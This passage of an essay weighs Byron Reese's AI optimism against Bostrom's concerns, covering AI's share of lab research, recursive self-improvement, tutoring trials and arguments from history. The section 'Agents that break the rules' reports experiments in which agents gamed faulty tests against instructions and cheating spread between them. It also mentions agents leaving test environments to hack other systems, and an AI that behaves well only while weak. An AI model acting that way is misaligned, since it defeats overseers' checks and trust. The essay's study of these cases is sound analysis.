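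Superintelligence may not require a fast loop. Legg and his former doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, led a 2026 DeepMind report on how AGI might lead to superintelligence. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), the report considers what would happen if AI never became smarter than a person but computing power kept growing. A thousand copies, multiplying tenfold each year, would become 100 million in five years. They could share what they learned and think far faster than people, and together they might amount to a superintelligence. The report also describes six obstacles along the way.

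### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude was doing. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, where "led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated each was. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

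The rise in six months is striking, though it is awkward that Claude graded its own contribution. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems so they can check such figures.

The 26% figure also measures a share of the work rather than speed. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times faster. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people have to check its work. A speed-up of this size would be valuable to a company but would fall far short of an intelligence explosion.

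Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not accelerated significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually good results of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment.

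The following month, by contrast, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own, and that he said people would keep overseeing it.

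Both statements could be true, because AI can contribute much of a lab's progress without making that progress faster. The October report is better evidence about speed because it uses an index over time. Four releases in five weeks show that a company is releasing models quickly, but not that it is improving them quickly.

At a conference in Berkeley in the summer of 2026, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI both said that recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027 or 2028. Sekhon said at the same conference that the technology was still far from that stage, but that betting against it seemed unwise. He also called recursive self-improvement the core reason for the industry's spending, which gives these companies an interest in believing it will happen. Reese could fairly say in December 2026 that no intelligence explosion had happened, but he could no longer say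 that almost nobody was trying to start one.

### Agents that break the rules

In experiments, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, have not always done what people told them to. Reese would have good grounds for calm if programs without volition always followed instructions.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code, but one test contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if, for example, it wrote code to produce the test's wrong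 answer.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record had any entries. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the sentence was left out.

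Cheating also spread. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

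This is a small version of the problem that Bostrom described to Reese. The people who set the task wanted working code, but the tests measured that imperfectly, and many agents broke explicit instructions in order to pass them. The agents may also have treated acceptance as permission, which Vaid thinks is one explanation. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. A new employee who saw a manager approve a forbidden shortcut might draw the same conclusion without intending to rebel.

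The behaviour is not inevitable either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Agents have behaved similarly elsewhere. In a DeepMind study of 100 agents, 14% cheated after the researchers had told them not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that agents left their test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in December 2026. An Anthropic monitoring system checks its agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked over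 20,000 of more than a billion actions, or about 0.002%. That figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were serious or how many dangerous ones the system missed.

None of this comes close to a takeover. A rogue AI would pursue aims its makers did not intend and resist correction, whereas Vaid's agents were often easy to correct. When agents could see one cheater and its work was not labelled, 61 of 80 cheated. After one warning from an honest agent the number fell to 12, and after two it fell to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then still cheated after one warning. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. To take over, a machine would have to keep its aim from one task to the next and gather the means to achieve it while people tried to stop it. Vaid did not test for that. Bostrom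 fears a machine that behaves well only while it is weak, and such a machine could have passed all of these experiments.

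## Whether the history of technology supports optimism about AI

Reese expects AI to turn out well mainly because earlier technologies did. Speaking to Foerch in *How AI Will Make Everybody—and Everything—Smarter*, he defined technology as "knowledge that magnifies human ability". A bullhorn makes people louder, a forklift makes them stronger, and AI makes them smarter. Reese thinks this will change the world more than the internet did.

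### The four ages

*The Fourth Age* divides history at points where several technologies arrived together and changed how people lived. The first were fire and language, about 100,000 years ago. Cooked food allowed bigger brains, which made language possible, and language let ten people plan how to kill a mammoth. Farming came some 90,000 years later and led to cities, where people could specialise. Reese regards specialisation as the source of all wealth. The wheel and writing appeared about 5,000 years ago and let rulers spread laws, move people and collect taxes across a whole nation. AI and robotics begin the fourth age.

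Reese told Wiltz that AI "effectively makes everybody smarter" and that it is hard to make this sound bad. But "everybody" includes people who want to do harm. His account of history is also less optimistic than his conclusion, since he told Foerch that agriculture brought warfare and slavery as well as cities. People today may be better off because their ancestors took up farming, but slaves in Babylon did not share in those later benefits.

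### *Infinite Progress*

Reese had made a bolder version of the argument in *Infinite Progress* (2013), which predicts that the internet and technology will end ignorance, disease, poverty, hunger and war. In CultureMap Austin's *Futurist Byron Reese speaks at SXSW*, he reasoned that technology has solved problems that once seemed unsolvable, so "we should expect all the problems that technology can solve to be solved". He also predicted free food, free energy, a guaranteed minimum income and a world that speaks only English.

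A hostile review, the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Silicon Gospel* (2013), describes how Reese expects this to happen. Each person would keep a "Digital Echo", a record of everything they do. Machines would pool these records and work out which choices lead to which results. This would end ignorance and, with medical data, disease. Cheap energy, robots and free enterprise would end poverty, and automated farms and genetic engineering would end hunger. On war, Reese lists 43 developments, including Facebook, that he says favour peace.

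The reviewer mainly objects that Reese treats political problems as technical ones. Hunger is the clearest case. Reese writes that people now starve because they have no money, and that humanity could end hunger but does not want it badly enough. If so, the world already has the technology to end hunger, and another invention may not help.

### Jobs, and what people would be for

*The Fourth Age* gives three views of what automation will do to employment. Machines might take the low-skilled jobs and leave some people permanently out of work. They might do everything better than people, including writing poetry, and eliminate every job. Or workers might use the new tools to produce and earn more, as they have before. Reese does not choose between these views in the book, but he told Foerch he feels strongly that workers will adapt and earn more. He says US employment has stayed steady for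 200 years (250 in Foerch's interview), even as electricity and the assembly line arrived.

The numbers are rough, since nobody measured American unemployment regularly for most of that time. The argument also depends on workers always having something they can do better than machines, which is why they kept finding jobs. A machine that did everything better would remove that advantage, so Reese's confidence about jobs depends on his doubts about AGI.

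Reese has a different argument in case machines do outthink people. In the excerpt from *The Fourth Age*, he takes up the question of what humans are for, which Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, expects people to spend decades asking. Reese's answer is conscious experience. His example is a man who tastes a strawberry while hanging between two tigers from a vine that a mouse is chewing through. Reese thinks the strawberry means so much only to someone who is conscious and about to die.

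This answer assumes that machines experience nothing, and Hinton already doubts this about today's systems. It also doesn't explain how the man would get his next meal if nobody needed his work. The guaranteed income in *Infinite Progress* would help, provided people still controlled the machines that produced the wealth.

### Agora

*We Are Agora* gives Reese's optimism a biological basis. Reese learned beekeeping at a Boy Scout camp and came to think of a hive as an animal. A hive regulates its temperature, which no single bee can do, and it may live for a century although each bee lives only a few weeks. In *Investigating Superorganisms and The Collective Intelligence of Humans*, a 2024 interview on the podcast This Anthro Life, Reese argued that people also form a living creature, which he calls Agora. No one person can mine the metal, fell the tree and mix the paint for a pencil, yet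 pencils get made, and Reese says that Agora makes them. An economist would say that prices and trade explain the pencils without such a creature. Reese believes that Agora is literally alive, but he is content for readers to treat it as a useful metaphor.

Skeptic's *Does Humanity Function as a Single Superorganism?* lists long-term progress among the things the superorganism theory is meant to explain. Reese told This Anthro Life that human nature has hardly changed in 2,000 years, but people have given up entertainments such as burning cats alive. He thinks they gave these up because Agora, the human superorganism, is maturing. Creatures that mature also grow old and die, so the comparison does not guarantee that progress will continue.

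AI's role in Agora is to bring knowledge together. In an essay for the first anniversary of ChatGPT, Reese and Brett Hurt, co-founder of the data company data.world, trace how life has stored information (Reese and Hurt 2023). For most of four billion years the only store was DNA, which holds about 700 megabytes in a human and takes millennia to change. Brains appeared about 500 million years ago and could learn something in seconds. With language, one person could warn another about a poisonous berry, while evolution might have needed 10,000 years to produce an aversion to it. Writing preserved knowledge after its owner died, printing made copies cheap, and the internet made knowledge searchable but left it scattered over billions of pages. Reese and Hurt see large language models as the first attempt to combine it all in one source.

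Reese told This Anthro Life that Agora consists of people, whom technology amplifies. On this account AI is neither a new member of Agora nor its brain, and he described a language model as something like "a fancy database". He worried that chatbots with names encourage people to think of them as alive, and that films about evil robots lead people to reason from fiction. These influences may explain some of the public's fear, and pointing them out is a fair response to Musk's talk of demons, but Bostrom's argument does not rely on fiction.

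Reese next expects sensors to record what people do and what happens as a result, a prediction similar to one he made in *Infinite Progress*. For instance, a frying pan might check food for botulism and add the result to a shared record. People could then learn from everyone else's mistakes. He compares this to searching a beach with a metal detector, which shows you where to dig but lets you decide whether to do it. The comparison suits a database better than it suits AI agents, some of which have broken explicit instructions.

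On the podcast Austin Next, Reese predicted that humanity "will spread to a billion planets", with a billion people on each, all able to live their best possible lives. Hurt, not Reese, mentioned on the same episode that humanity might invent AGI along the way.

On The Futurists in December 2023, Reese also discussed the conflict between AI "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and accelerationists, who want to develop it faster. His essay with Hurt, published two weeks earlier, suggests a moderate position. Reese and Hurt predict a great leap forward but say people must be "prudent in how we proceed", because every earlier advance brought disruption. The dangers they list include climate change and new diseases, but not a loss of control over AI.

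Reese is much more pessimistic about intelligence in general. He told This Anthro Life that intelligence tends to destroy itself, which is a common explanation for why nobody has found signs of life elsewhere in the galaxy. He used this idea to explain why Earth has only one intelligent species. A planet with no intelligent species cannot deflect an asteroid, and one with several blows itself up, so planets with exactly one are the most likely to last. This is speculative, but if it is right, it is a reason not to build an AGI, which would be a second intelligence on the planet. Reese could reply that no machine will ever be intelligent in that sense, but then his optimism once again depends on his doubts about AGI.

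### Do AI tutors make students smarter?

One benefit that Reese and Hurt describe is AI tutoring, which researchers have begun to test. The two cite Sal Khan, founder of the online learning platform Khan Academy, who wants every student to have a personal AI tutor.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, for two years. In each of 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial maths sessions, while the other grades had their usual lessons. Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI. Most students rarely used the tutor. Even in exercise sessions where they made a mistake, the median student wrote to it only 17% of the time. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of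 reasoning. Three years after Khanmigo's launch, Khan Academy's leaders admitted that for most students it had been "a non-event".

A trial in Sierra Leone, described in Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), had better results. Half of 48 maths classrooms, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Teachers also planned and led the lessons, so the gain was not due to Gemini alone.

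Stronger students gained more, so the trial fell short of making "everybody" smarter. Its figures imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for one who started equally far below.

Two other trials were encouraging. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes whose instructors designed the AI tools. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam.

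One reason for such mixed results may be that students can use AI either to learn or to avoid learning. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in exams taken without it. A version that gave only guidance avoided this harm. Reese's forklift lets a driver lift a tonne without building the driver's muscles, and AI can likewise make people more capable while they use it without making them smarter.

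### From past progress to future progress

Reese told Foerch that humanity has had 5,000 years of "pretty much nonstop progress", and that he does not understand why people think it is about to stop. But anyone who looks back on the past will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was, so survival so far is weak evidence that the danger was low.

The evidence would be limited even without this problem. If every century had carried a 1% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 60% chance of surviving the 50 centuries since writing began (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). Surviving this long makes a high, constant risk unlikely, but it is not enough to distinguish a 1% risk from none. It is even weaker evidence about new dangers such as nuclear weapons, which have existed for only about 80 years, and superintelligence, which does not yet exist.

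Reese's own writing suggests another way AI might differ from earlier technologies. He thinks people rule the planet only because they are the smartest thing on it. Fire, farming and writing made people more powerful and left them the smartest. The earlier ages are a reasonable guide to AI if it does the same, but they include nothing comparable to an AI that becomes smarter than people.

Reese told Wiltz that machine learning assumes "the future is like the past", when often it is not. His own argument has a similar weakness, because he also finds a pattern in the past and extends it.

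Reese could reply that every forecast relies on the past in some way, and that he can explain the pattern. New tools cause problems, people notice, and they change the tools or their own habits. Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo in 2026 to start automatically because students were not asking it for help. This is a good reason to expect schools and workplaces to adapt to AI. But people adapt by learning from mistakes they survive, and Bostrom told Reese that extinction would leave no chance to learn.

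Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) complains that optimists seldom ask why technology has been good for people so far, or how anyone would control an AGI. Reese has thought about the first question but has said much less about control. He does not think progress happens by itself. He told This Anthro Life that from about 1650 writers imagined education for everyone, elected rulers and legal equality for men and women, and that people then built much of what those writers had described. He also mentioned the idea that frightening science fiction can stop a bad future from happening. If so, warnings about AI may help progress continue.

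Reese's hopes are also compatible with Bostrom's fears. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might cure ageing or kill everyone, and more would be lost in a catastrophe if the future could have been very good. Reese's billion planets would hold a billion billion people, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing that future is an expected loss of a trillion lives. Not everyone accepts a calculation that counts people who may never be born, and Bostrom left them out of his 2026 paper.
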